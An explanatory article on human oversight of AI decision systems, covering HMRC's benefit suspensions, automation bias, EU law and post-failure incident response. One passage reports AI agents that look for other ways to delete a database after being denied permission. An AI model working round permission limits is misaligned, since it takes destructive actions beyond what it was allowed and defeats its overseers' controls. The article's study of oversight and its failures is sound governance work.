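# Human oversight of AI: improving judgement before a decision or organising the response after a failure

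## Human control before, during and after an automated decision

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the harm it can do. Benefit offices, hospitals and employers use such systems to propose or make decisions about people. The systems make mistakes, so laws and company policies usually put a person in charge of checking. That person can act before a decision takes effect, while the system is running, or after a wrong decision has affected someone. Researchers and officials disagree about which of these moments matters most. Some think the important choice comes earlier, when an institution decides whether to use the system at all.

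### A check that moved

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families. People who move abroad usually lose the right to it, and some never tell HMRC they have left. HMRC therefore had the Home Office, the interior ministry, match claimants' records against airline passenger data and return the names of those who seemed to have been out of the country for more than 12 weeks. The matching involved no AI, but HMRC staff were in the same position as people who check an AI system's list of suspect claims.

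The passenger data had known gaps because it recorded an intention to travel, so a family that cancelled its holiday could look as if it had left and never come back. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first looked up flagged claimants in payroll tax records and dropped the case if the person was evidently still working in Britain. The National Audit Office reports in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) that this check removed 12% of the matches. HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 other claimants and found 61% of them ineligible, so even with the check, about four in ten of those who lost their payments were not found ineligible.

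For the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process. In a written answer to the UK Parliament (2025), the government said it wanted to "streamline the process". HMRC told the auditors, more specifically, that the experienced staff were not available and that the check was too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. Calls rose sharply, and newspapers and members of Parliament took up the complaints. At the end of the month HMRC stopped opening new cases, trained the new staff to do a simpler payroll check, and ran it on the claims it had already suspended. This check alone reinstated 5,327 payments by mid-November. Other claimants could now confirm their eligibility by telephone. HMRC apologised and offered compensation to anyone who could show financial loss or distress. By April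 2026 it had paid a total of £3,200 to 51 people.

HMRC eventually confirmed about 14,000 of the suspended claims (59%) as eligible, though some may have been confirmed because the telephone route required no documents. Even so, the timing of control mattered. A payroll check at the start would have spared perhaps 5,300 eligible claimants from suspension, though probably somewhat fewer, because the later version of the check was more lenient. It would not have helped the remaining 8,700 or so, whom the payroll records did not clear and who depended on what HMRC did after stopping their payments.

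### Gates, switches and reviews after the fact

HMRC also told the auditors that it had automated none of this and that a member of staff made each decision to suspend. This arrangement is usually called a *human in the loop*, meaning that an output takes effect only after a person has approved it. Nevada's employment agency has chosen the same arrangement for an AI system. The Nevada Independent's article *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a Google-run tool that reads the evidence from an appeal hearing over unemployment benefit and drafts a ruling in about five minutes. A human referee must then sign the ruling, and the agency expects that review to add 10 to 30 minutes. The referee is carrying out *human review*, which means examining one particular output with the power to accept, change or reject it. Replacing the draft with a different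 ruling is an *override*.

With a *human on the loop*, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as when an operator follows a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the person in the loop a gate and the person on the loop a switch. The two differ in what happens if the person does nothing. If a clerk goes home with fifty proposed refusals still unread, the claimants wait for a decision if the clerk is a gate, but the refusals go out if the clerk is a switch. A widely used scale of automation puts the two arrangements at adjacent levels, with the computer acting if the human approves at one level and allowing a limited time for a veto at the next. Baum and Laux object that this makes a difference in kind look like a small step.

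*Review after the fact* begins once decisions have taken effect, when somebody reads the logs, audits a sample or follows up complaints. If a supervisor checks a day's decisions in the evening before the office releases them, the supervisor can still stop each one, so this is ordinary control with a delay. Baum and Laux class true after-the-fact review as a slow form of being on the loop, meant to correct the system so that its future decisions improve. A benefits office also has to provide *redress*, which means reversing the old decision for the person it harmed and compensating them. HMRC did some of both, but an organisation could correct its system very well and never provide redress.

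*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the drawbacks of each arrangement. Approving every decision gives the tightest control, but it is slow, and under a heavy caseload it becomes rubber-stamping. Watching the system as it runs keeps decisions fast but depends on sustained attention. Reviewing overall performance works at almost any volume but detects harm to individuals late.

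*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three separate traditions. In aviation, the human was there to prevent accidents; in the debate on autonomous weapons, to authorise the use of force; and in machine learning, to supply feedback for training. Only the first two have much to do with oversight. Baum and Laux go further and argue that being in the loop is never in itself oversight, since a clerk who must click "approve" on every refusal, and does so without reading, is a necessary part of the process but oversees nothing. They hold that an overseer always stands outside the chain of decision, ready to correct it. Here "human oversight" has its looser, ordinary meaning, which covers gates, switches and later reviews, but approval without reading still does not count.

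*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four things a person needs to oversee a decision effectively: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. HMRC's temporary staff had the power to change the outcome, since they could decline to suspend a payment. But once the payroll check had moved to the end of the process, they lacked the information most likely to give them a reason to decline.

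### Automation bias

A reviewer with good information may still go along with the machine because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, despite evidence that it is wrong. It takes two forms, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. A clerk makes an error of commission by refusing a claim because the software proposed refusal, although a payslip in the file proves entitlement. A clerk makes an error of omission by missing a problem that a careful reading would have found, because the software raised no alarm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same two forms and lists among their causes people's preference for mental shortcuts and the belief that the automated system knows better.

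Errors of omission are different from a simpler workflow problem. Staff who see only the claims that the software has flagged cannot correct the ones it missed, however alert they are.

### The Dagstuhl framework

In the summer of 2025, researchers from AI, human-computer interaction, psychology, philosophy and law spent a week on these questions at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer-science meeting centre in Germany. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues describe the meeting in *Challenges of Human Oversight*. The meeting's main outcome was a general framework, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) published in *Keeping an Eye on AI*.

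Human oversight has been defined as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, a colleague who happens to spot an error is not exercising it; an organisation has to assign people to the job and train them. Under this definition, oversight succeeds to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, so naming a responsible person on an organisation chart does not count as success.

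The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, uses a different test. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats oversight as meaningful when it improves the quality of decisions. The EDPS considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. Oversight can reduce harm without meeting this test. For example, a hospital that withdraws a faulty tool the day after its first bad result reduces harm considerably but does not improve the decision that went wrong.

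Gaube and colleagues then distinguish three increasingly demanding standards of effectiveness. *Handover* requires people to take control when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence, which they can do safely only if they know what is going on at that moment. *Error detection* requires them to recognise inadequate behaviour in a system that appears to be working, and to decide whether to override it. *Synergy* requires them to intervene on wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, well enough that person and machine together do better than either would separately.

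Two rates help show the difference between error detection and synergy. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong AI outputs that a reviewer corrects. The *false override rate* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. In an invented example, a tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 900 cases out of 1,000. A reviewer with a catch rate of 50% corrects 50 of the 100 errors. With a false override rate of 5%, the same reviewer also changes 45 of the 900 correct answers to wrong ones, leaving 905 correct. Although the reviewer corrects half the errors, accuracy rises by only half a percentage point. Whether this counts as synergy depends on how the reviewer would have scored without the tool.

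The framework also splits oversight into three layers, illustrated with an example from radiology. An AI tool reads head CT scans, marks regions where it finds signs of bleeding, gives a probability, and moves suspicious scans up the queue. The radiologist remains responsible for the report.

| Layer | Who | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reporting the scan | The tool's marks and scores for one patient, set against the images and the patient's history | Ignore or override the output, look again, get a second opinion, raise an urgent alert |
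| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Weekly or monthly patterns: alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, shifts after an update | Recalibrate or retrain the model, change the interface or the protocol, restrict or suspend the tool |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audits, adverse-event reports, negligence claims | Order retraining, restrict the tool's use, withdraw its approval |

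Suppose the hospital changes its scanning protocol and the tool begins to miss small bleeds. It leaves one patient's bleed unmarked, and the scan drops down the queue. The radiologist may still see and report the bleed, in which case the real-time layer has worked. If the radiologist is reassured by the missing mark and overlooks the bleed, neither of the other two layers will help this patient in time. At the monthly review, a senior radiologist may notice a cluster of discrepancies that began with the new protocol and suspend the tool for such cases. A regulator who receives several adverse-event reports may require the vendor to retrain the model, which would protect patients in other hospitals too.

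The layers depend on each other more than a diagram of them suggests. Overrides by front-line radiologists are among the main signals available to the systemic layer. If the radiologists miss the bleeds, they log no overrides, and the monthly figures look fine until patients come back ill. The radiologist also has two roles, having to sign every report and being supposed to watch the tool from a critical distance. Baum and Laux think this dual role invites automation bias, and they recommend an independent overseer at a higher layer to compensate.

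All three layers apply to a tool the hospital already uses. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight cannot address every risk and must be part of a larger system of risk management. Whether the hospital should have bought the tool is a matter for that larger system.

### Three views of what the person is for

On the *amplification view*, oversight should improve human judgement so that the decision is better before it affects anyone. A supporter would say that HMRC's mistake was to remove the payroll records and the experienced staff from the start of the process.

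On the *response view*, human control matters most after a failure, when people must contain, investigate and repair it. In the autumn of 2025, the claimants' calls needed to quickly reach somebody with the power to stop new cases and restart payments.

On the institutional view, the main check is a public, evidence-based decision on whether and how to use a system. Its supporters would point to a workshop in May 2025 where working-level staff dropped the early check. There was no formal risk assessment, and no single senior official was answerable for the scheme.

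One can hold parts of all three views, but they compete for the same staff and money and differ on several questions of fact. The amplification view depends on reviewers noticing wrong outputs and mostly leaving right ones alone. If they do this badly, there must be reason to think that better screens, more time or more training would help, and would keep helping once the machine is more accurate than its reviewers. The response view depends on errors coming to light. Many of HMRC's claimants received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, and the records of someone who gives up on such a letter look much like those of someone who has moved abroad. The response view also depends on harm being reversible, and while HMRC can pay arrears, a hospital cannot recover the time lost while a bleed went untreated.

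The difficulty for the institutional view is that evidence gathered before deployment may no longer describe the system people later deal with. The board that recommended HMRC's rollout had seen results from a pilot that included the payroll check, and no rule required HMRC to tell the board that the check had moved.

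## The view that human review should improve the decision itself

The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, an opinion article from June 2026, states the amplification view with great confidence. Its example is Diana, a senior bank manager in Kuala Lumpur who answers to regulators for the decisions of her bank's lending model. She questions the model, flags suspect outputs and corrects them. "The model was never the hard part of AI governance," the author writes, because the bank can buy a better model next quarter but cannot so easily buy Diana's judgement.

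The author's main evidence is a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases and were right nearly nine times in ten. Of those roughly 640 overrides, perhaps 570 improved the reading and 70 made it worse. This is a good result, especially as the tool alone would have missed hundreds of blood clots. But these figures cover only the cases where the radiologist and the tool disagreed. They leave out clots that both missed, so we can't use them to calculate what share of the tool's errors the radiologists caught.

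### Engelbart's architect

The idea that a computer should strengthen a person's judgement is much older than current AI. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force's research office, proposed a research programme for "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation". He imagined an architect designing a house on a hillside with a computer "clerk". The architect sketches a layout, and the clerk draws it from any angle. When he checks for glare, the clerk calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart saw the computer and the architect's training, language and working methods as parts of one system, and thought designers should improve them together.

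A reviewer of AI outputs usually has a different job from Engelbart's architect, who starts with his own idea and uses the computer to work out what follows from it. A clerk in a benefits office, for example, receives a finished proposal and has to check it for errors, often before forming an opinion of the case. Engelbart's programme is a good model for designing tools, but it gives little reason to expect people to be good at checking.

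### Facts, values and the power to refuse

The first argument for human review is that a reviewer can have relevant information that the software lacks. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, describe a teacher whose student keeps doing badly. Software that applies fixed standards will mark the student down, but the teacher can talk to the student, learn of difficulties such as caring for siblings, and extend a deadline or arrange tutoring. The EDPS gives a similar example from welfare, where an applicant's hardship may be real but undocumented. It is hard to deny that people can learn such facts, but they have to look for them. A reviewer who looks only at the data the software used will have no more information about the applicant than the software had.

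People also weigh values that the system does not represent, such as whether it is fair for a family to lose its benefit over a late form. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues in general terms that people or institutions must be able to set and revise an autonomous system's purposes and standards, but accepts that they can delegate routine decisions and even verification. One can therefore agree that human values should govern a system and still doubt that a person needs to check each case.

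The amplification view also depends on individual reviewers applying those values well. An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which the EDPS describes, suggests that they may not. It involved 1,400 professionals and covered decisions in human resources and lending. The researchers used one AI system that they had designed to reduce bias and another without that protection. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

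Finally, a person can refuse, and can answer for the result. Corrêa and colleagues point out that an AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot compensate a victim, and the threat of liability does not deter it. A named reviewer can be held legally responsible, which is a reason to name one, but doing so does not improve the decisions. The EDPS also warns that organisations may use the reviewer as a scapegoat for bad design or procedures.

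The power to override an algorithm improves decisions only if reviewers are free to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the algorithm, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had heavy caseloads and little guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

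Supporters conclude that governance should give reviewers the information, time, training and authority to say no. If an organisation replaces the reviewer with a better model, it loses whatever the reviewer knew that was not in the data. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026), a paper from a workshop of academics, companies and regulators, finds that existing governance frameworks emphasise human oversight and accountability but give less guidance on how to evaluate the resulting workflow. A bank could follow such a framework without learning how much of her day Diana spends checking outputs, or whether she is getting worse at it.

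### How European law adopted the idea

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

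Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender that has an employee approve every refusal can argue that it does not apply, even if the employee never disagrees with the software. The EDPS rejects this reasoning, though it offers no legal interpretation. If operators accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS considers the process automated in effect. Corrêa and colleagues add that the EU's Court of Justice has linked meaningful human intervention to fairness in cases about credit scoring and airline passenger records.

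The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22, which remains unchanged for now. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), of the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that under the proposal a company could justify automation as "necessary" merely because it had designed its service that way. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed a negotiating position in October 2026, but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has one too, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

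The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, is more specific about what the person needs. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending, policing and welfare. The rules divide the work of oversight between the *provider*, which supplies the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

The provider's part is in Article 14. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires a design that people can oversee effectively while the system is in use. The people in charge must be able to:

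- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

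According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a risk, and report serious incidents. Article 73 applies if the deployer cannot reach the provider.

In a benefits office, then, the provider of a fraud-detection system would have to give the clerk a score they can interpret and a way to reject it. The office would have to choose a clerk who knows the benefit rules and has the authority to reject the score. Both the system's design and the office's management matter, because an override button is of little use to a clerk who is judged only on how many cases they close.

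The weak point of this view is automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that the Act makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of the bias but does not adequately address its causes in design and the workplace. Even awareness is hard to verify. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining when oversight is effective, or when an overseer has recognised the bias, as an unsolved problem. An inspector can easily confirm that a screen carries a warning, but finding out whether a clerk resists a wrong score requires counting the errors the clerk catches. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 explicitly requires a catch rate.

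These duties do not apply yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products, such as medical devices. Stand-alone systems on the market before the 2027 date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

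The Omnibus also softened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Article 26 still requires training for people who oversee high-risk systems.

Some Asian countries are moving in a similar direction. The World Economic Forum article describes a Vietnamese law, in force since March 2026, that bans obstructing the human mechanisms that control AI. It also describes a Malaysian proposal for a right to review by someone with the authority and competence to overrule the machine.

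### Twelve assumptions that the EDPS rejects

The EDPS shares the amplification view's aim, because it calls oversight "meaningful" only if it improves decisions. It calls oversight "effective" if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, by preventing or mitigating harm, promoting fairness, or making decisions better and more accountable. However, most of its 2025 paper is about why organisations fail to achieve this, and the paper rejects twelve common assumptions.

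| Subject | Assumption | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The system will operate in the conditions its designers expected | Real settings vary; road markings, for example, may be missing or damaged |
| Technology | The system will hand unusual cases to a person | It may have no mechanism for doing so, even when it detects high uncertainty |
| Interaction | Automation does not influence human judgement | A recommendation frames the choice in advance |
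| Interaction | A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Routine acceptance makes it automated in effect |
| Interaction | Operators have the authority to decide | They may fear the consequences if they override an output that proves right |
| Interaction | People and machines work better together | The pair may combine human slowness with machine inflexibility |
| Interaction | Operators have adequate means to override | Controls may be slow, and information unclear |
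| Interaction | Explanations improve oversight | A simple explanation can make a wrong output more convincing |
| Interaction | Oversight can make up for a poor system | Subtle faults escape even well-trained people |
| Behaviour | Operators know what to do | Many organisations give no clear rules for stepping in |
| Behaviour | Operators are able to do it | People take over badly in a sudden emergency |
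| Behaviour | Operators have intentions that fit the role | Targets may reward speed or profit |

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the EDPS's example of the last problem. From 2016 to 2019 the government matched welfare recipients' reported income against tax data and sent debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper check because internal targets put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. A clearer screen would not have helped much. Supporters of the amplification view could fairly reply that the agency should have changed the targets, but then the quality of review depends on managers as well as reviewers.

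The EDPS chose its cases to illustrate failures, so they show that each assumption can be wrong, but not how often. It still supports review, and recommends enough time for each case, training that includes known system failures, and regular external audits of how operators behave. But it insists that oversight should "complement, not compensate for, systemic weaknesses", and that organisations must not use it as an excuse for deploying a defective system.

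### Agents that wear out their overseers

In their August 2026 position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that AI agents make human review harder. An agent carries out a task in many steps and may edit files or make payments along the way. They want people to supervise agents because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do. But they think the way companies now build and deploy agents makes people worse at supervising them.

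Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair some software. The programmer wants the job done but is also supposed to check each step. The agent keeps asking for permission, and after a while the programmer approves without paying much attention. Reviewing the work properly would mean following the agent's plan, reasoning and tool use, which accumulate faster than anyone can read them. Experienced developers therefore take shortcuts. They trust the agent to follow its plan, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also get less practice at programming, and may lose the skill they need to recognise a mistake.

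In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi say more bluntly that "oversight degrades the overseer."

They also suggest that the damage could reinforce itself. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may produce more of them without any developer intending it, and the next users will have even less reason to look closely.

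The evidence for these claims is uneven. Research on automation goes back decades, but part of the argument about agents rests on users' own accounts of boredom and lost attention. The brain activity study the authors cite measured people writing essays with a language model, which is a different task from supervising an agent. The authors call the feedback loop "potential".

They propose six kinds of support for the overseer:

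- *Strategic friction* makes users think before they approve, for example by having them record their own view before they see the agent's.
- *Decision design* saves attention for choices that need it. An agent might finish a logical unit of work and then present all the changes together.
- *Behavioural monitoring* looks for fading attention, such as shorter reviews with an unchanged approval rate. An organisation can also plant known errors and see whether the user catches them.
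- *Training and exercises* include regular work without AI, so that people keep the underlying skill.
- *Workload and scheduling* measures include compulsory breaks and rotation between tasks.
- *Role design* gives the job to somebody with the right expertise who does not benefit from approving the output.

Whether such designs work in trials is a separate question, and some of the supports have obvious drawbacks. The authors admit that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that users may dislike systems that stop them from relying too much on AI.

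The authors also answer several objections. One is that people learned how far to trust search engines, so they may adapt to agents too. The authors reply that a search engine returns a page to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. They welcome better explanations and records but point out that people need attention to use them, and that no interface will fix a shift that is too long. Another objection is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. The authors reply that nobody has demonstrated this yet, and they doubt that training on human approval will achieve it if the people approving are worn out.

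Several of their supports, including breaks, planted errors and audits, work even when the overseer's judgement is poor at that moment. This position is more modest than the one in the story about Diana. It relies less on an exceptional person and more on an employer willing to measure and protect the quality of review, even when that slows the work.

### What the view has to show

For the amplification view to be right, reviewers must correct more outputs than they spoil. If *p* is the share of AI outputs that are correct, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate, review raises accuracy only when

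$$c(1-p) > fp.$$

The left side is the share of all cases that the reviewer corrects, and the right side is the share that the reviewer changes from right to wrong. If the tool is right 90% of the time, the catch rate must be more than nine times the false override rate for review to improve accuracy. A reviewer who catches half the errors must therefore override fewer than one in 18 correct answers. The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which is often unrealistic. A hospital may accept several needless second looks to find one missed bleed.

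Organisations can most easily measure how often reviewers agree with the machine, but this rate does not show whether review improves decisions. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Officers could reach that rate by checking every case carefully and usually finding the system right, or by hardly checking at all. To tell which happened, an auditor has to know which recommendations were wrong.

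## The view that human control is mainly an organised response after failure

Spanish police officers had to judge each VioGén score without knowing whether it was wrong. Supporters of the response view think this is a poor moment to ask for human judgement. They would set limits, let an AI system act within them, and watch the results. Once there was evidence that something had gone wrong, people would take charge, stop the harm, find the cause and put things right.

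### The case against approving everything

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told the technology site The Register in June 2026 that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports his comparison with a hospital emergency room, where a nurse responds to every alarm on the first day. After weeks of false alarms, the nurse becomes less disciplined and eventually fails to respond to a real emergency. Brandwine calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes normal. He expects people who repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions to go from doing a good job to an okay job, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job."

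This is an engineer's judgement from experience, and the article gives no measurements. But there is also an arithmetical reason to expect people to do better after a failure. If a machine is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer improves accuracy only if their catch rate is more than 99 times their false override rate. If claimants first do most of the searching by challenging decisions, and half of the decisions they challenge are wrong, the same reviewer's catch rate only has to be higher than their false override rate.

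Someone who investigates a failure usually has more information, too. For example, a family could explain by phone that it had cancelled its holiday, which HMRC's passenger data could not show.

Software also tends to repeat its mistakes. A reviewer who overturns a wrong refusal helps one claimant, but the software will make the same mistake again unless somebody studies the overturned refusals. An investigator who finds the cause can often correct many cases together, as HMRC did with its late payroll check.

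Repeated error is central to Palmer's argument in *The red flag for AI?* (2026). Palmer runs national cyber defence for a small island state. His title refers to a British law of 1865 that required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. He thinks that having a person review every decision before it takes effect will slow AI down in the same way. He would control repeated errors with testing before deployment, live monitoring, and "circuit breakers" that halt a misbehaving system. He still values the authority, competence and independence expected of reviewers, but he wants the oversight system as a whole to have these qualities, with clear routes for people to contest a decision and get it corrected quickly. He would also have a second, genuinely different AI model do some of the checking.

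Palmer makes an exception for a small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual. He thinks these should still involve a person who can hear the individual and change the outcome. The exception covers much of what European law is concerned with, including many decisions on benefits, jobs and loans. He mostly objects to organisations extending the legal requirement to everything else they do.

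He also quotes the opposite view from the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities, which said in 2025 that oversight will probably achieve little if people can seek a remedy only after a decision has affected them. Which view is right depends on how much harm a wrong decision does before it is corrected. If an agent files an invoice in the wrong folder, somebody can move it next week with almost no harm done. But a family that loses its benefit for two months may fall behind on the rent, even if it later gets all the money back.

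### What Brandwine would do instead

Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end", in which a person remains responsible for an agent's work without approving each step. If an agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage, whoever deployed the agent has to answer for it. Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the activity log shows when an agent acted on an employee's behalf and doesn't record the action as the employee's own. According to The Next Web, this distinction should make employees think about how they deploy agents without making them afraid to.

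A log like this is very useful to investigators, but much of the rest of Brandwine's proposal is about prevention. Amazon uses fixed rules that forbid destructive actions, a limit on what each agent may do, and narrower permissions generated for each task. Brandwine describes agents that persist with one bad approach, such as deleting and recreating a database they were asked to upgrade. An agent told only that it lacks permission to delete the database looks for another way to delete it. He says Amazon gets much better results by also explaining that the deletion would disrupt a live service.

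Brandwine wants to replace repeated human approval with limits that do not depend on anyone staying alert, and to make sure that somebody is responsible for the result when those limits fail. He is not proposing to wait for outages and then clean up. He also says that Amazon is balancing the risk of untested software against the risk of falling behind. That is a company's reason for accepting some failures, and the people affected by them may not share it.

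Google, Microsoft and IBM want different things, although the article presents them as agreeing with him. Google Cloud's chief operating officer describes cyber defence led by AI and overseen by people, which is close to a human on the loop. Microsoft's chief executive discusses turning a company's workflows into AI systems that improve with use. IBM wants people to be accountable at every stage of development, and warns that a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering".

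### From the first sign to the repair

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI tool that decides claims by itself. After a software update, the tool starts to read monthly wages as weekly ones and refuses part-time workers because they seem to earn too much. The table traces the office's response. Organisations divide the jobs involved differently, but somebody has to do each one.

| Step | In the benefits office | Who decides | What must exist beforehand |
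|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | An adviser sees three part-time workers with refusals for high pay | Anyone can raise the alarm; a duty manager opens an incident | A contact point that somebody watches; figures for the normal refusal rate |
| Triage | The manager estimates how many people the fault affects and how badly | The duty manager | Written levels of severity |
| Containment | The office stops the tool from issuing refusals | A named manager who needs nobody else's permission | A tested off switch; an earlier version; staff who can decide claims by hand |
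| Preservation | Staff copy the tool's inputs, outputs and version history | The technical lead | Detailed logs that an update cannot overwrite |
| Investigation | Engineers trace the fault to the update | An investigator from outside the team that runs the tool | A contract that makes the provider share its records |
| Correction | The office reopens every affected refusal and pays arrears | Officials with the legal power to reopen claims | A way to find the affected claims; money for compensation |
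| Notification | The office tells claimants, the provider and the regulator | A senior official | A list of whom to tell, and by when |
| Change | The provider repairs the tool, and the office tests it on part-time workers' claims | The official answerable for the tool | Conditions for switching it back on |

In practice, the order is looser. The office may have to notify a regulator before the investigation has found anything, and claimants who can't pay their rent need money before the engineers have finished. Evidence of what the new version did should be preserved early, because reinstalling the old one may destroy it.

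An office can contain the fault in three main ways. Pausing the tool is quickest, but claims then pile up. Rolling back to the previous version keeps the office working, if the provider kept that version and it was sound. Returning to manual work avoids the software, but an office that bought the tool to employ fewer people may no longer have anyone who knows the rules well enough. HMRC had to train its temporary staff before they could run even the simpler payroll check.

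Whoever is on duty must also be able to stop the tool on incomplete evidence. An unnecessary pause delays the office's work by perhaps a day. If the manager first has to persuade the director who championed the tool, the refusals continue in the meantime.

To correct the error, the office must answer complaints and also look for the part-time workers who did not complain, since many will have assumed that the refusal was right. It can find them only if its logs record the wage the tool used in each case.

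Nearly everything in the last column of the table costs money before anything goes wrong. An organisation that drops prior review to save money may be tempted to cut these preparations too, which would leave it with neither kind of control.

### What companies must report

The AI Act turns part of this sequence into a legal duty. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale, in the country where the incident happened. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to:

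- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

"Indirectly" widens the definition considerably. A hospital tool that moves a patient down the queue injures nobody by itself, but the delay may.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. It has at most 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. The provider may send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

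After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before making any change to the system during its investigation that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The regulator then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

It is uncertain whether the faulty wage calculation would count as a serious incident. Nobody has died, so this probably depends on whether the refusals breached a duty that protects fundamental rights. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes many terms in the definition as undefined or vague. Article 73 also does not expressly require anyone to pay the claimants what they are owed.

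The European Commission should have issued guidance on these terms by 2 August 2025. It published a draft that September. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which covers events up to at least late May 2026, lists the final guidance as unpublished.

Article 73 has little or no practical effect yet. The online text still gives its original start date of 2 August 2026. But the law firm Cooley reports that the Digital Omnibus came into force six days before that date and postponed the high-risk rules until at least December 2027. Another firm, Pinsent Masons, lists incident reporting among the obligations of the high-risk regime. Since the article covers only high-risk systems, providers probably have nothing to report under it until the postponed rules apply. Older stand-alone systems may be exempt even then because they were already on the market.

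According to Orrick, the Omnibus also gives the EU's AI Office sole supervision of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the office will receive some of the serious incident reports.

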